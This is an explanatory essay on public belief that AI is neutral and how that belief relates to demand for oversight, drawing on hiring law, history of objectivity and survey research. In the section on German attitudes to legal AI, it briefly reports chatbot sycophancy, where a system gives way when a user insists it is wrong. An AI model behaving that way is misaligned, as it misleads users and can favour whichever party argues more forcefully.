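# Belief in Machine Neutrality and the Demand for AI Oversight

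## What people mean when they call a machine neutral

Neutrality belief is the assumption that a machine's output is free of prejudice, self-interest or favouritism. People held it about cameras and official statistics long before anyone held it about artificial intelligence (AI), and some now extend it to software that ranks job applicants, summarises the news or gives personal advice. The belief matters because of what might follow from it. Someone who takes a machine to be impartial may see little reason to check its output, and a public that takes machines to be impartial may see little reason to regulate them. Testing either guess requires some care with the word "neutral", which can stand for at least four claims:

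1. *No motives.* The machine wants nothing, so it has no grudge to act on and no friend to help.
2. *Consistency.* The machine treats identical inputs identically.
3. *No makers' values.* The people who built the machine left none of their own preferences or priorities in it.
4. *Group fairness.* The machine's results show no group bias, meaning no systematic difference in outcomes or error rates between groups of people that the task does not justify.

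People rarely specify which they mean. "The computer only looks at the numbers" could mean any of the four, and people can easily offer evidence for one as though it supported the rest.

### A screening program with one cut-off

Suppose an employer buys a program that scores job applicants out of 100 and passes everyone who scores 70 or more. One hundred people apply from each of two groups, A and B. Sixty pass from group A and thirty from group B.

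The program is consistent because two applicants with the same score get the same result, whichever group they belong to. It also has no motives. But the groups' pass rates are 60% and 30%, a ratio of 0.5.

The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the ban on job discrimination, has a standard for judging such gaps. Under its 1978 guidelines (EEOC, 2024), enforcement agencies generally regard a group's selection rate as evidence of "adverse impact" when it is less than four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group. Group B would have needed 48 passes to reach that threshold. The guidelines make an exception for differences based on small numbers, but it doesn't apply here, because a gap this wide would occur less than once in ten thousand tries if both groups had the same chance of passing. Smaller gaps can also fall below the threshold. Raghavan and Kim (2026)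 give the example of a procedure that selects 67% of Black applicants and 90% of white applicants, a ratio of 74%. They observe that computer scientists trying to build fair models have often used the ratio between selection rates to measure legal compliance.

A ratio of 0.5 does not prove group bias, though, because the task might justify the difference. Similarly, under the guidelines, adverse impact counts as discrimination unless the employer has validated the procedure, for instance with data showing that scores predict important parts of job performance. If two procedures are about equally valid, the employer should use the one with less adverse impact.

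Suppose there are two versions of the program. The first scores applicants for a transcription job on a typing test, and the scores predict how well people do the work. The second scores them on years of unbroken employment, which don't predict job performance. Members of group B happen to have fewer of those years. Both versions pass 60 and 30. Only the second has group bias, but nobody could discover that by watching the programs run without data on how the people hired went on to perform.

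The makers' values enter the program when they choose what to score and where to set the cut-off. A manager who disliked group B could have chosen to score unbroken employment to put its members at a disadvantage, and the program would carry out his preference without having one of its own. Equal results across groups also don't guarantee consistent treatment of individuals. A lottery that draws 45 names from each group has a ratio of 1.0, but two applicants with identical records can get opposite results.

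American officials currently disagree about which of these things should matter legally. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department issued an opinion that the guidelines are unconstitutional. It reasoned that they pressured employers into racial discrimination by exposing them to liability for unequal outcomes, whatever the employer's likely intent. The federal personnel office, OPM, then removed references to the guidelines from its own regulations. The EEOC has sent a proposal to rescind the guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Before any final rule had come out, the National Law Review reported that the agency's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027.

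Liability does not depend on the guidelines. *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (Daily Report, 2026) explains that employers can still be liable for "facially neutral" policies that fall disproportionately on a protected group. The EEOC has taken its guidance on AI hiring tools off its website, but the National Law Review points out that the underlying statute covers those tools like any other selection procedure. The choice of test makes a large difference for the screening program, because an inquiry into intent finds nothing unless somebody picked the score to keep group B out, while an inquiry into results immediately finds the figure of 0.5.

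### Machines as a cure for human weakness

The belief is partly right. A fixed cut-off is the same for the first applicant on Monday morning, the last on Friday afternoon, and a relative of the director. The historian Theodore Porter said in Triple Canopy's interview *The Greatest Number* that systems that run on personal discretion work especially badly for people whom others see as different, and that this can happen without any ill will or self-dealing. He also thought that rules could leave room for professional judgment.

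A chatbot is less consistent than a fixed cut-off because its answer depends on the exact wording of the question and on random sampling. *Irresponsible Counselors* (Bertina and Shakeri, 2026) argues that users still experience chatbot advice as neutral and non-judgmental, even though design decisions, training data and later adjustments to the model all shape it. The paper is an essay that does not measure users' beliefs, so this claim is best read as a hypothesis.

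The idea that machines could supply a discipline that people lack goes back to nineteenth-century science. *The Image of Objectivity* (Daston and Galison, 1992) traces it through scientific atlases, the illustrated reference works that taught anatomists or botanists what to look for. Earlier atlas makers were proud of their judgment in picking a "typical" or "ideal" specimen. From the mid-nineteenth century, their successors came to see this judgment as a temptation and turned to photographs and self-recording instruments to keep it from influencing the images. Daston and Galison call this ideal mechanical objectivity, which means reaching results by impersonal procedures so that no one's judgment intrudes. Scientists of the period praised machines as patient, tireless and always alert, whereas a human observer's attention wandered and hand trembled. They also valued machines for having no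 theories and for offering what Daston and Galison call "freedom from will".

Freedom from will is the no-motives claim, and it is true of a camera. But somebody still had to decide which liver to photograph and from which side, just as somebody has to decide what a screening program will score. Daston and Galison argue that the modern notion of objectivity combines historically separate ideas, and that people use the word for emotional detachment, procedural correctness and empirical reliability alike. This helps explain why people treat the four claims as one. Because a machine is obviously detached, a listener who has only one word for all three qualities may assume that it is also procedurally correct and empirically reliable.

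*Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (Porter, 1996) argues that institutions want impersonal rules because of distrust. Strong professions can use discretion, while weak or exposed ones fall back on calculation. Leading American accountants argued in the 1920s and 1930s that bare figures often mislead and that accountancy is an art of interpretation. They largely lost, because regulators feared that investors would not trust accounts without standardised categories.

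A 1936 law required the US Army Corps of Engineers to find that benefits exceeded costs before it could build any flood-control project, and powerful rivals attacked its figures. On the Kings River in California, the Corps and the Bureau of Reclamation each applied its own cost-benefit method to the same dam and got contradictory results. The political fight lasted more than a decade and pushed the government towards uniform methods. Porter describes the authority that economists gained from such methods as "a kind of power grounded in a presumption of impotence". Others gave them a role in important decisions on the understanding that they would follow rules rather than their own judgment.

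This history supports two opposite predictions about AI. An organisation under suspicion can use a formula to deflect scrutiny, which suggests that people will check AI less. But the Corps's formula also gave its opponents something specific to challenge, which suggests more checking. Railroads and utility companies went to congressional hearings and made the engineers explain their sampling, freight forecasts and interest rates. They won few of these disputes, but they made agency discretion very hard to defend.

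Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, suggest that AI systems can have the same kind of authority. On their account, people defer to a machine's output because an organisation has delegated a task to it and written rules around it, even where the system doesn't understand its role. They raise this in their review as a question for research. If they are right, some deference to machines depends little on believing that machines are neutral.

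### Can an artifact carry values?

Philosophers of technology have argued for decades over the claim that machines carry none of their makers' values. The best-known case against it is Langdon Winner's, from 1980: bridges designed to make parts of a city harder to reach by public transport. Other scholars have since disputed the history. Joseph Pitt defended neutrality in a 2014 article that took its title from the slogan about guns not killing people. Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, sets out Pitt's argument in two premises:

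1. If an artifact embodied moral values, people would be able to identify those values empirically from the artifact.
2. People cannot identify moral values empirically from an artifact.

It follows that artifacts do not embody moral values, and Pitt means that they cannot, so a single possible counterexample would refute his thesis. Doubts about Winner's bridges therefore matter less than one might expect, because a bridge that somebody *could* build for that purpose would also be a counterexample. Nor do critics of neutrality need to think that every artifact is political.

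Heyndels accepts the demand for empirical evidence but thinks it can be met. On this view, Pitt's case looks strong only while one describes artifacts in purely physical terms. A physical description of a city bench with anti-homeless spikes mentions metal points of a certain height. But people make benches for a purpose, and a description that leaves out this function does not describe the object as a bench. Investigators can find out what an artifact is for and use that to identify the values it serves. Heyndels thinks values can also come from harmful functions that no designer intended.

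Much of the disagreement is about what "value" means. Pitt defines a value as somebody's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs. Only people endorse things, so this definition nearly settles whether machines are neutral before anyone examines one. Heyndels replies that a value is the thing endorsed, such as fairness or loyalty, and that an object can promote or obstruct it.

Heyndels seems to have the stronger argument about software, because the cut-off and the scoring formula are written down, and anyone with access can read them and ask whom they favour. Nobody can read a large language model's priorities from the numbers inside it, so the evidence has to come from testing its answers. But even if Pitt were right and all the values stayed in the programmers' heads, group B would be no better off, because the ratio would still be 0.5.

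### From belief to rules

Heyndels warns that developers can use the thesis that technology is neutral to evade responsibility for the harm their products do. An article from the technology-ethics institute IEET says the thesis seems to absolve inventors and also suggests leaving innovation free. *On Guns and other Devices* asserts that most people regard technologies as neutral, and links that view to the National Rifle Association's opposition to gun control.

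These arguments are about what the belief implies, and people who hold it need not follow them. Someone who thinks guns are neutral and only users do wrong could consistently want strict licensing of users. Believing that a tool is neutral may shift the demand for rules from the tool to its users without reducing it.

Any test of the prediction has to distinguish two responses. *Scrutiny* is testing a particular output, such as by checking, questioning or appealing it. *Demand for oversight* is support for standing controls on AI, such as disclosure, audits, human review, liability or regulation. A rejected applicant who asks the employer to recheck her score is scrutinising. If she supports a law requiring yearly audits of all screening programs, she is demanding oversight. She might do either without the other. A careful user may feel that she can catch errors herself and needs no regulator,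 while a trusting user may want audits so that she can keep trusting AI.

Individual checks and standing controls also catch different faults. Rechecking one score can reveal a typing mistake or a misread form, but the ratio of 0.5 appears only when somebody collects the results of all 200 applicants. For that reason, the EEOC guidelines tell employers to keep records of selection by race and sex as a standing control.

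The worry is that belief in machine neutrality weakens support for rules through a series of steps. A person assumes that a machine is impartial, perhaps through the machine heuristic, a mental shortcut that treats machines as accurate and fair. She then relies on its output more than she would on a human's, although experiments have found both a preference for algorithmic advice (algorithm appreciation) and a preference for human judgment (algorithm aversion). Because she relies on the output, she checks it less. When it does harm, she sees no prejudice in the machine, so she blames it and the people behind it less than she would blame a human decision-maker. Because she sees little wrongdoing, she asks for fewer rules.

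Each step can fail while the others hold. People rely on machines they consider biased because the machines are quick and cheap. They skip checks because they are tired or lack the expertise. Support for rules can even rise as blame falls. A voter who concludes that nobody in particular is at fault when a program discriminates may want regulation more, because there is no one to sue.

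## How many people think AI is less biased than humans

In March and April 2026 the polling company Ipsos asked 23,532 adults in 32 countries whether they trust AI "to not discriminate or show bias towards any group of people", and whether they trust people not to. On average, 55% trusted AI and 47% trusted people. In Britain, only 38% trusted AI, according to Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026). Of the four claims that "neutral" can stand for, this wording comes closest to group fairness.

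AI leads by only eight points, and the lead varies widely between countries. The table adds four countries from the 2025 round of the same survey to show the range.

| Country | Year | Trust AI | Trust people | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 2026 | 57% | 31% | +26 |
| Poland | 2025 | 58% | 33% | +25 |
| South Korea | 2026 | 52% | 35% | +17 |
| Indonesia | 2025 | 78% | 67% | +11 |
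| Sweden | 2025 | 28% | 22% | +6 |
| United States | 2026 | 41% | 38% | +3 |
| Singapore | 2025 | 70% | 71% | −1 |
| Great Britain | 2026 | 38% | 41% | −3 |

Ipsos interviewed about 735 people per country on average in 2026. A random sample of that size has a margin of error of between three and four points, so the American and British gaps could easily be chance, but the Brazilian gap is too large for that. Unusually few Brazilians trust people, while the 57% who trust AI is close to the international average. The same pattern appears in Poland and South Korea.

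In countries where more people trust AI, more people also tend to trust humans. In Ipsos (2025), Indonesia is near the top on both questions and Sweden is at the bottom on both. Across all 30 countries, the correlation between the two answers is about 0.85. Much of a country's score for AI therefore seems to reflect something more general, such as trust in others or a tendency to agree with survey statements. This makes the gap between the two scores a better measure of belief in AI neutrality than the 55%.

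The gap between trust in AI and trust in people doesn't measure how many individuals think AI is less biased than humans, because respondents rated the two in separate questions. Ipsos (2024) nonetheless summarised that year's results by reporting that in 29 of 32 countries, more people think humans are likelier than AI to discriminate, with Ireland the only country to lean the other way. In Brazil, the share of adults who trust AI but not people could be anywhere from 26%, if everyone who trusts people also trusts AI, to 57%, if nobody trusts both. In Britain, the range is 0% to 38%. People who trust neither may still think one is worse than the other.

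The average share of people who hold this belief has hardly changed, from 56% in Ipsos' *Global Views on A.I. 2023* (2023) to 54% in both 2024 and 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that the countries in the survey change from year to year, so it is safer to follow single countries. The American figure was 38% in 2023, 41% in 2024, 37% in 2025 and 41% in 2026. Over the same period, Britain's fell from 47% to 38% and Brazil's from 66% to 57%. These figures show no sign that the spread of chatbots has persuaded people that machines are impartial.

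Younger people are more likely to trust both AI and humans not to discriminate. In 2025, 61% of Generation Z trusted AI and 49% trusted people, compared with 44% and 39% of baby boomers. Age and education probably don't explain the differences between countries, though. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports that people in emerging economies are more trusting of AI in general, even after controlling for both.

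Sampling may explain some of the difference between countries. Ipsos warns that its samples in Brazil, Indonesia and a dozen other countries are more urban, educated or affluent than the general population. In 2023, 61% of people with high incomes trusted AI to be unbiased, compared with 52% of people with low incomes, so the figures for those countries are probably somewhat too high.

### American answers since 2018

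In 2018, well before chatbots were common, the American polling organisation Pew Research Center asked Americans to choose between two statements about computer programs. *Public Attitudes Toward Computer Algorithms* reports that 58% said programs will always reflect the biases of their designers, while 40% said programs can make decisions free from human bias. Half of adults under 30 chose the second statement, compared with 34% of those aged 50 and over.

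Pew also described four programs and asked whether each would be fair to the people it evaluated. About half of Americans thought a score that helps decide who gets parole would be fair. Only 33% thought so about software that analyses videos of job interviews, and 32% about a personal finance score that draws on many kinds of data about people's behaviour.

The racial differences are hard to explain by a single attitude to machines. Black Americans were more likely than white Americans to call the finance score fair (45% compared with 25%), but also more likely to call the parole score unfair (61% compared with 49%). They may have been judging each program against what they knew of lenders and parole boards, though Pew did not test this.

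Pew Research Center's *AI in Hiring and Evaluating Workers* found that 47% of Americans surveyed in December 2022 thought AI would do better than humans at treating all applicants the same way. Only 15% thought it would do worse, 14% expected no difference, and most of the rest were unsure.

The 40% and 47% figures come from questions that differ in almost every respect, so the increase does not show that belief in neutral machines has grown.

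### What the wording does to the answer

The 2018 question was about what is *possible*, so someone who thinks that every program in use today is biased, but that a careful team could build a fair one, belongs with the 40%. The alternative answer was also very strong, since it was that programs *always* reflect their designers' biases. The Ipsos question is about whether people trust AI as it is. By coincidence, the figure for Americans is similar, but it measures something different.

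The 2022 Pew question asked people to compare AI with humans, which makes agreement much easier. Someone who believes that AI is somewhat biased and hiring managers are badly biased should answer that AI would do better, but should not agree that they trust AI not to discriminate. This may be why 47% of Americans told Pew that AI would do better, while only 38% told Ipsos six months later that they trusted it to be unbiased.

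Pew's phrase "in the same way" also describes consistency, and even the biased version of the screening program was consistent. A respondent who meant only that AI is consistent could have given the same answer as one who thought it was fair in every sense.

Pew asked separately about racial and ethnic bias in hiring, and 79% of Americans said it is a problem. Of those, 53% thought more use of AI would reduce the problem and 13% thought it would make it worse, which is 42% and 10% of all adults. Black adults who saw a problem were more divided, with 47% expecting improvement and 20% expecting the opposite. So more people expected AI to help than to hurt even when the question named race, at least when the alternative was hiring by humans.

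The answer also depends on which humans AI is compared with. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues, 2026) reports a June 2025 survey of 488 Germans, with quotas for age, gender and education. Respondents rated whether AI systems' recommendations are trustworthy, fair and unbiased, and rated the German legal system on three matching statements. AI averaged 2.92 out of 5 and the legal system 3.20, a statistically significant difference. Yet when Ipsos asked Germans about "people" a few months earlier, AI came out slightly ahead, by 47% to 44%. This may be because "people" brings to mind a rude stranger or a prejudiced boss, while a court has procedures, appeals and a duty to be impartial.

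People also tend to view specific uses of AI less favourably than AI in general. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* finds that most people remain sceptical of AI in that sector. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviews 251 studies and concludes that public attitudes depend heavily on the domain. People are more supportive where AI seems to assist human skill, as in medical diagnosis, and more sceptical where it seems to replace judgment or threaten rights. General questions leave respondents to imagine their own example, so two people who disagree may be thinking of different systems.

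Finally, fewer people bring up AI's impartiality on their own than agree with it when a survey suggests it. In 2022, Pew Research Center asked people whether they would want to apply to an employer that uses AI to help with hiring, and their main reason. Among the 32% who would, 28% mentioned that AI could be objective, fair or unbiased. That is about 9% of all adults, far below the 47% who chose the favourable answer when Pew offered it. Among those who would not apply, only 3% specifically mentioned design flaws that could lead to discrimination, which is about 2% of all adults. Asking for one main reason lowers both numbers, but whether AI is biased does not seem to be the first thing most people think of.

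### Neutral, but easy to manipulate

Respondents' written answers show that the belief can be mixed. Kieslich and colleagues gave their German respondents a story about a tenant and a landlord who both use generative AI to learn about their rights. The two fail to agree and go to court, where another AI tool mediates the dispute without a human judge. Respondents then wrote down the risks and benefits they saw and explained how they weighed them.

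One respondent praised "the incorruptibility and safe use of our legal system" that AI would bring, free of influence from individuals. This is the claim that AI has no motives. Another thought AI could be fair because it "takes much more into account than a judge could". This respondent inferred fairness from knowledge, apparently without noticing that a well-informed judge can still be partial.

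Others accepted that AI is neutral but still distrusted it. A third respondent called its neutrality an advantage, but warned that AI has only the information people give it, so someone could abuse it by spreading fake information. A fourth had noticed that chatbots give in when users disagree with them: "If you write to it that something is wrong, it often adopts this opinion." This tendency, which researchers call sycophancy, is a serious defect in a mediator, because a system with no stake in the dispute could still side with whichever party argues with it more skilfully.

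These respondents have found a real weakness in the inference that a machine without motives will give impartial results. Such a machine can't be tempted, but the interests of the people who supply its information or pay for it can still bias its results. In the 2026 Ipsos survey, 61% of Britons said they would trust a generative AI tool less if they knew that advertisers influenced its answers.

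The researchers' count of risks and benefits gives some idea of how common each view is, which the quotations don't, because they were selected to illustrate themes. Respondents named more just and neutral decisions as a benefit, but much less often than practical gains. For legal advice, they mostly expected help with procedures and savings of time and money, and for mediation they mostly expected savings. Their most common worry for both was that the AI would make errors.

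People who rated AI as fairer also rated its benefits higher relative to its risks, by roughly 0.3 points on a five-point scale for each extra point of perceived fairness. Their views on the fairness of the courts made no detectable difference, which counts somewhat against the idea that people turn to legal AI because they have given up on judges. But the survey measured everything at once, so general enthusiasm for AI could be driving both perceived fairness and acceptance. All the predictors together, including age, education and politics, explained only about 11% of the variation in acceptance.

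### Agreeing and acting

The hiring survey gives the clearest reason not to infer behaviour from belief. Although 47% of Americans thought AI would treat applicants more alike than humans would, 66% said they would not want to apply to an employer that used it in hiring. Among these reluctant applicants, 44% said that AI would miss the human side or that they preferred a human. One man in his forties told Pew Research Center that to an AI "I'm not a person, just a series of keywords". Such people may dislike identical treatment itself, because they hope somebody will look beyond the form and make an exception for them, which a strictly impartial machine would not do.

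People's stated preferences are also a poor guide to what they do. A woman in her twenties said she would apply because she would need the job: "It's not like I have much of a choice." In the 2026 survey, Ipsos found that 63% of people on average, and 50% in Britain, use AI tools they don't fully trust. People can also trust AI to be fair and still want controls on it. In Indonesia, where 78% trusted AI to be unbiased in 2025, 91% wanted products to disclose their use of it.

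Biały and colleagues distinguish trust from acceptance, which they define as willingness to use AI. Scrutiny is also separate from acceptance, because a willing user may or may not check the output. Nearly 60% of the studies in their review relied on surveys, and about 12% used survey experiments, in which researchers vary what respondents read and compare the answers. Neither method normally records what people do with real AI output.

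Self-reports of checking have the same problem. In Britain, 74% say they don't trust AI outputs enough to use them without checking. But checking a legal summary can take an hour, so many of the 74% may only skim it to see whether it sounds right, and a biased summary can sound as plausible as a fair one.

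## What leads people to assume a machine is impartial

People believe AI is impartial for different reasons, and those reasons determine when the belief appears and what might change it. Someone who thinks machines are fair because they have no feelings may change her mind when she meets a chatbot that seems to have some. If she only thinks a machine is fairer than her boss, getting a better boss may be enough. Communication researchers have mostly studied the simpler explanation that people apply a ready-made stereotype of machines without much thought.

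### The machine heuristic

The idea comes from Sundar (2008), in *The MAIN Model*, a chapter on how young people decide what to believe online. Sundar, a media researcher at Penn State, argued that people can't check everything they read, so they rely on heuristics, which are simple rules such as "experts can be trusted". An expert's name can trigger such a rule, and so can a feature of the technology. When the source is a machine, there are three steps:

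1. *Cue.* A reader notices that a machine is the source, perhaps because a label says that a computer picked the news stories.
2. *Stereotype.* The cue brings to mind a general belief that machines are objective and have no ideology.
3. *Judgment.* She concludes that this particular selection of stories is objective.

She can get to step 3 without reading the stories.

People are more likely to use a heuristic when the cue is available as they decide, the rule comes to mind easily, and the rule is relevant to the decision. A label in small print may therefore have no effect because people miss it, and a prominent label on a list of the year's funniest jokes may have none because impartiality matters little there. Sundar also thought that people sometimes apply a heuristic deliberately, as part of a careful analysis. More often they are unaware of it and can say only that the message feels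 credible, which makes the process hard to study by asking them.

The evidence in 2008 was thin. In an earlier experiment, people read identical online news stories and rated them higher in quality when they thought a computer, rather than news editors, had chosen them. Sundar offered the machine heuristic as the probable explanation, but readers could have given the same ratings if they simply disliked editors. Their favourite source was "other users", who have ideologies of their own, so perceived objectivity can't have been the only factor.

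### Measuring the stereotype

Yang and Sundar (2024), in *Machine heuristic*, developed a questionnaire to measure how strongly a person holds the stereotype. They wrote possible items based on their own definition of the concept and 270 people's answers to open-ended questions. Another 448 people then rated the items. The researchers used exploratory factor analysis to look for groups of items that people tended to answer alike, without fixing the groups in advance. Because this method can pick up patterns that exist only by chance in one sample, they surveyed 411 more people and used confirmatory factor analysis to test whether the new answers fit the same groups.

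The result was a scale of seven items and six sets of labels for machines: expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex. Someone with a stronger stereotype should agree more with all seven items. The labels together make up the stereotype, but a person doesn't have to hold all of them. Someone could think that machines are expert and efficient without thinking that they are especially fair. A high score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that someone believes machines are neutral, and Yang and Sundar describe the heuristic mainly as an assumption that machines perform better.

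The validation supports the claim that the items measure something coherent. It takes an experiment to find out whether people use the stereotype when they judge a particular output.

### When the same cue counts against a machine

"Rigid" is on the list of labels because the stereotype is partly unflattering. Molina and Sundar (2024), in *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?*, distinguish a positive machine heuristic, that machines are more accurate and precise than humans, from a negative one, that machines can't make nuanced subjective judgments. If a social media platform announces that an AI has removed a post, one user may think that the AI has no political motive, while another thinks that it can't recognise a joke, and both could be right.

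The negative heuristic is a doubt about machines' competence, and people can have it without believing that machines are biased. It may lead them to check a machine's output more carefully even while they still think of the machine as neutral.

Whether people trust a machine's judgment depends partly on the case. Marie Ozanne, a researcher quoted in Newswise's *Users question AI's ability to moderate online harassment*, found that people seem to question an AI moderator more than a human or unidentified one when there is doubt about a post. Their doubts about the AI can be fairly easy to reduce. Penn State reports that in another moderation experiment, participants who could add words to the list the AI used to classify posts trusted it as much as a human editor.

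### No mind, so no motive

People can also reason their way to the belief. Psychologists have found that people rate computers and robots as less capable than humans of having mental states, especially desires and emotions. If a machine wants nothing, it can't want one group to get jobs over another. The German survey respondent who praised AI's "incorruptibility" seems to have reasoned this way. The same reasoning may explain why people see less prejudice in a machine that discriminates than in a person who does.

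But people also see faults in a decision-maker without feelings. In 2022, psychologists published six experiments on what Americans expect a computer to consider when it makes a decision. In the first four, participants read about a bus company on trial after a bus killed a woman's dog, and predicted whether a human judge and a computer judge would find the company guilty. Some of the evidence was about the accident itself, such as a witness who was right 85% of the time and said the bus belonged to the company. The other evidence was purely statistical: the company ran 85% of the buses in the area.

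People usually find a witness more convincing than a statistic, even when the percentages are the same. The researchers expected participants to think that a human judge would share this preference and a computer would not.

The first four experiments did not support this, because participants expected both judges to convict more readily on a witness's word. The fifth, with 707 people and a story about a taxi, did support it, as participants expected the human judge to favour witness evidence by about half a point on a seven-point scale and the computer to treat both kinds of evidence alike.

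The sixth experiment, with 935 people, found that the conflict probably came from how the judges were presented. The first four experiments had shown cartoon-like pictures of the judges, and the fifth had used only text. When participants saw a picture, they expected the computer to favour the witness by 0.47 points, compared with 0.76 for the human. With text alone, the figures were 0.05 and 0.72. The researchers suspected that the cartoons made the case look like fiction, in which computers often think like people.

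In all six experiments, participants thought the computer was more likely than the human to act on uncertain evidence. In the second, they rated the likelihood of a conviction at 5.3 out of 7 for the computer and 4.6 for the human. In the fifth, the gap was larger for punishments than for rewards. The researchers suggested that people expect a computer to act more readily because they think it can't feel doubt.

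These expectations fit consistency much better than group fairness. A judge who convicts a company because it runs most of the buses is deciding an individual case from a group statistic. An applicant could complain that a program did the same to her if it rejected her because people like her tend to do badly. People who imagine a computer that "only looks at the numbers" seem to expect it to decide cases this way. They might still call it impartial because it would treat everyone the same way, though the experiments did not ask about fairness.

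### Distrust of human judges

A machine can also seem impartial mainly because people seem so biased. Penn State's *People who distrust fellow humans show greater trust in artificial intelligence* describes how Molina and Sundar studied this with 676 Americans, who thought they were helping test a content moderation system. Each participant read definitions of hate speech and suicidal ideation and then saw one of four social media posts. The researchers also told participants whether the system had flagged the post, and whether an AI, a human or both had made the decision.

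People who distrusted other humans trusted the AI's decisions more, apparently because they saw machines as accurate, objective and free from ideological bias. Conservatives also trusted AI moderation more, which the researchers thought might reflect distrust of mainstream media and social media companies. Experienced technology users trusted it less because they doubted that it could detect nuance in language.

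Molina and Sundar could randomly assign the moderator but not how distrustful people were, so something else about distrustful people might explain their answers. Not every kind of distrust goes with a more positive view of AI. In a survey of 6,643 people in ten European countries, Araujo, Brosius and colleagues found that people who trusted institutions more were more positive about AI that recommends news or moderates content, while those who trusted the media more were more negative. Perhaps people compare AI with whoever it would replace, such as editors, but also need some trust in whoever would run it.

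*Biased Humans, (Un)Biased Algorithms?* (Pethig and Kroenung, 2022) tested the comparison more directly by having participants choose between an algorithm and a human evaluator, who was a man for some and a woman for others. Its three studies included 1,107 Americans recruited through Amazon's crowdwork site, Mechanical Turk.

In the first study, unemployed people could earn 50 cents if the evaluator rated their chances of finding work above another participant's. The second study had people imagine applying for their dream job, and the third had them imagine applying for a new role at their own company. The table gives the women's answers, which for the third study are average preferences on a scale from 1 (definitely the human) to 7 (definitely the algorithm).

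| Study | Women | Preference for the algorithm over a man | Preference for the algorithm over a woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment chances | 76 | 66% | 39% |
| Dream job | 164 | 46% | 25% |
| New role | 288 | 3.52 out of 7 | 3.02 out of 7 |

The difference is in the same direction each time, so it is probably real, but it may be smaller than it looks. In the second study, the planned sample produced a difference of 44% to 31%, which was not statistically significant. The researchers then recruited 200 more people. They disclosed this, but adding participants after a nonsignificant result makes a false positive more likely. The third study's result only just reached significance. In both imagined scenarios, women on the whole still preferred a human, even when the human was a man.

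It is less clear that the women chose the algorithm because they thought it was neutral. In the third study, participants rated the objectivity of both evaluators on an 11-point scale. On average, women rated the algorithm 0.60 points above a male manager but 0.27 points below a female one. Perceived objectivity statistically accounted for over half of the effect on their preferences. However, both this result and the difference in ratings narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

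The women also gave these ratings after stating their preference, so they may have been justifying their choice. They rated whether the evaluator's judgment would be logical, rational and attentive to the facts, and none of the four items was about prejudice or favouritism.

The men's answers suggest another explanation. They rated the algorithm 0.35 points above a female manager and 0.34 points below a male one, nearly the reverse of the women's ratings. Perhaps both sexes expect better treatment from their own. The instructions told people in the imagined scenarios to choose whichever evaluator gave them the best chance, so a woman who picked another woman may have been hoping to be favoured more than to be judged fairly.

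Other experiments suggest that the comparison with humans matters, though not always. *Artificial Intelligence Can't Be Charmed* (Claudy, Aquino and Graso, 2022) found that people thought AI more capable of impartiality than humans, but still preferred that humans allocate scarce resources. That preference reversed when the researchers drew attention to possible human bias. *Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024) found that over 60% of participants in an experiment on redistributing money chose an algorithm over a human. Concern about biased decisions did not explain their choice, so choosing a machine is poor evidence that someone thinks it is neutral.

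*Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas, 2025) uses the term "deferred trust" for turning to AI out of distrust in people. The researchers asked 55 Colombian students whom they would consult in 30 situations, such as dating the invention of the light bulb or wanting revenge on someone. In the three situations examined closely, students who had less trust in priests, peers and other adults chose AI more often. This is weak support for the idea, because the models used to predict students' choices scored only 0.54 to 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction.

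### Experience of racial discrimination

If distrust of human judges encourages belief in machine impartiality, the belief should be more common among people whom human judges treat badly. Some evidence supports this. In experiments from 2021, belief in the fairness of algorithms led members of racial minorities to prefer algorithms to human decision-makers. Monica Anderson of the Pew Research Center told the news site Capital B that some respondents to its hiring survey had been victims of racial discrimination and saw AI as a way to avoid it.

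In the same survey, though, Black Americans were also more likely than others to expect AI to make bias worse. Experiencing discrimination can make people distrust the company that builds the software as well as the interviewer.

Racial differences may matter less when people know how well each option performs. Gaskell's *Efficiency Rather Than Fairness Wins For AI Decision-Making* describes a Berkeley study in which 9,000 Americans chose between decision-makers for bail and loans after seeing simulated performance statistics. People of every racial group tended to choose the more efficient one, whether human or algorithm, with a slight preference for humans.

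People also disagree about what an impartial machine would do. According to *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025), people of all political views and identities approve of fair algorithms and condemn discriminatory ones, but they are divided over "affirmative" algorithms, which favour marginalised groups. Racial minorities and liberals rate these as highly as fair ones, while conservatives and members of the dominant racial group rate them as badly as discriminatory ones.

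### Does the stereotype cause the judgment?

In *How do people react to AI failure?*, Jones-Jang and Park (2023) describe the machine heuristic as having an if-then-therefore structure. They cite other researchers' advice to measure the cue, the stereotype and the judgment separately. An experiment that varies only the label can show that the label affects people's judgments, but not that a stereotype causes the effect.

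Even the effect of labeling a news story as automated is inconsistent. *The effects of AI attribution source priming and story topic* (2025) notes that experiments on news bylines have variously found that readers prefer automated authors, prefer human ones or see little difference. A theory with both a positive and a negative heuristic can explain any of these results after the fact, so it is useful only if it predicts who will respond in which way.

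Beliefs about machines should affect how people treat machines but not how they treat humans. An experiment with 160 people making airline reservations supported this prediction. Participants were more willing to share their credit card details with a machine agent than with a human one. Those with a stronger prior belief in machines were especially willing to share them with the machine, but no more willing than others to share them with the human. This is good evidence that the stereotype affects behaviour, but the experiment concerned security, and someone can trust a machine with a card number without thinking it is impartial.

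The evidence on perceived bias is weaker. Jung, Piercy and Spence (2026), in *Normalizing AI*, showed 233 people a short tweet that made a factual claim, accurate for some and inaccurate for others. The tweet came from a human journalist's profile or an AI news bot's. People who agreed more with the machine heuristic saw less bias and more objectivity, but whether the source was human or AI made no significant difference overall. A difference appeared only among strong believers in the heuristic, in an analysis the researchers had not planned.

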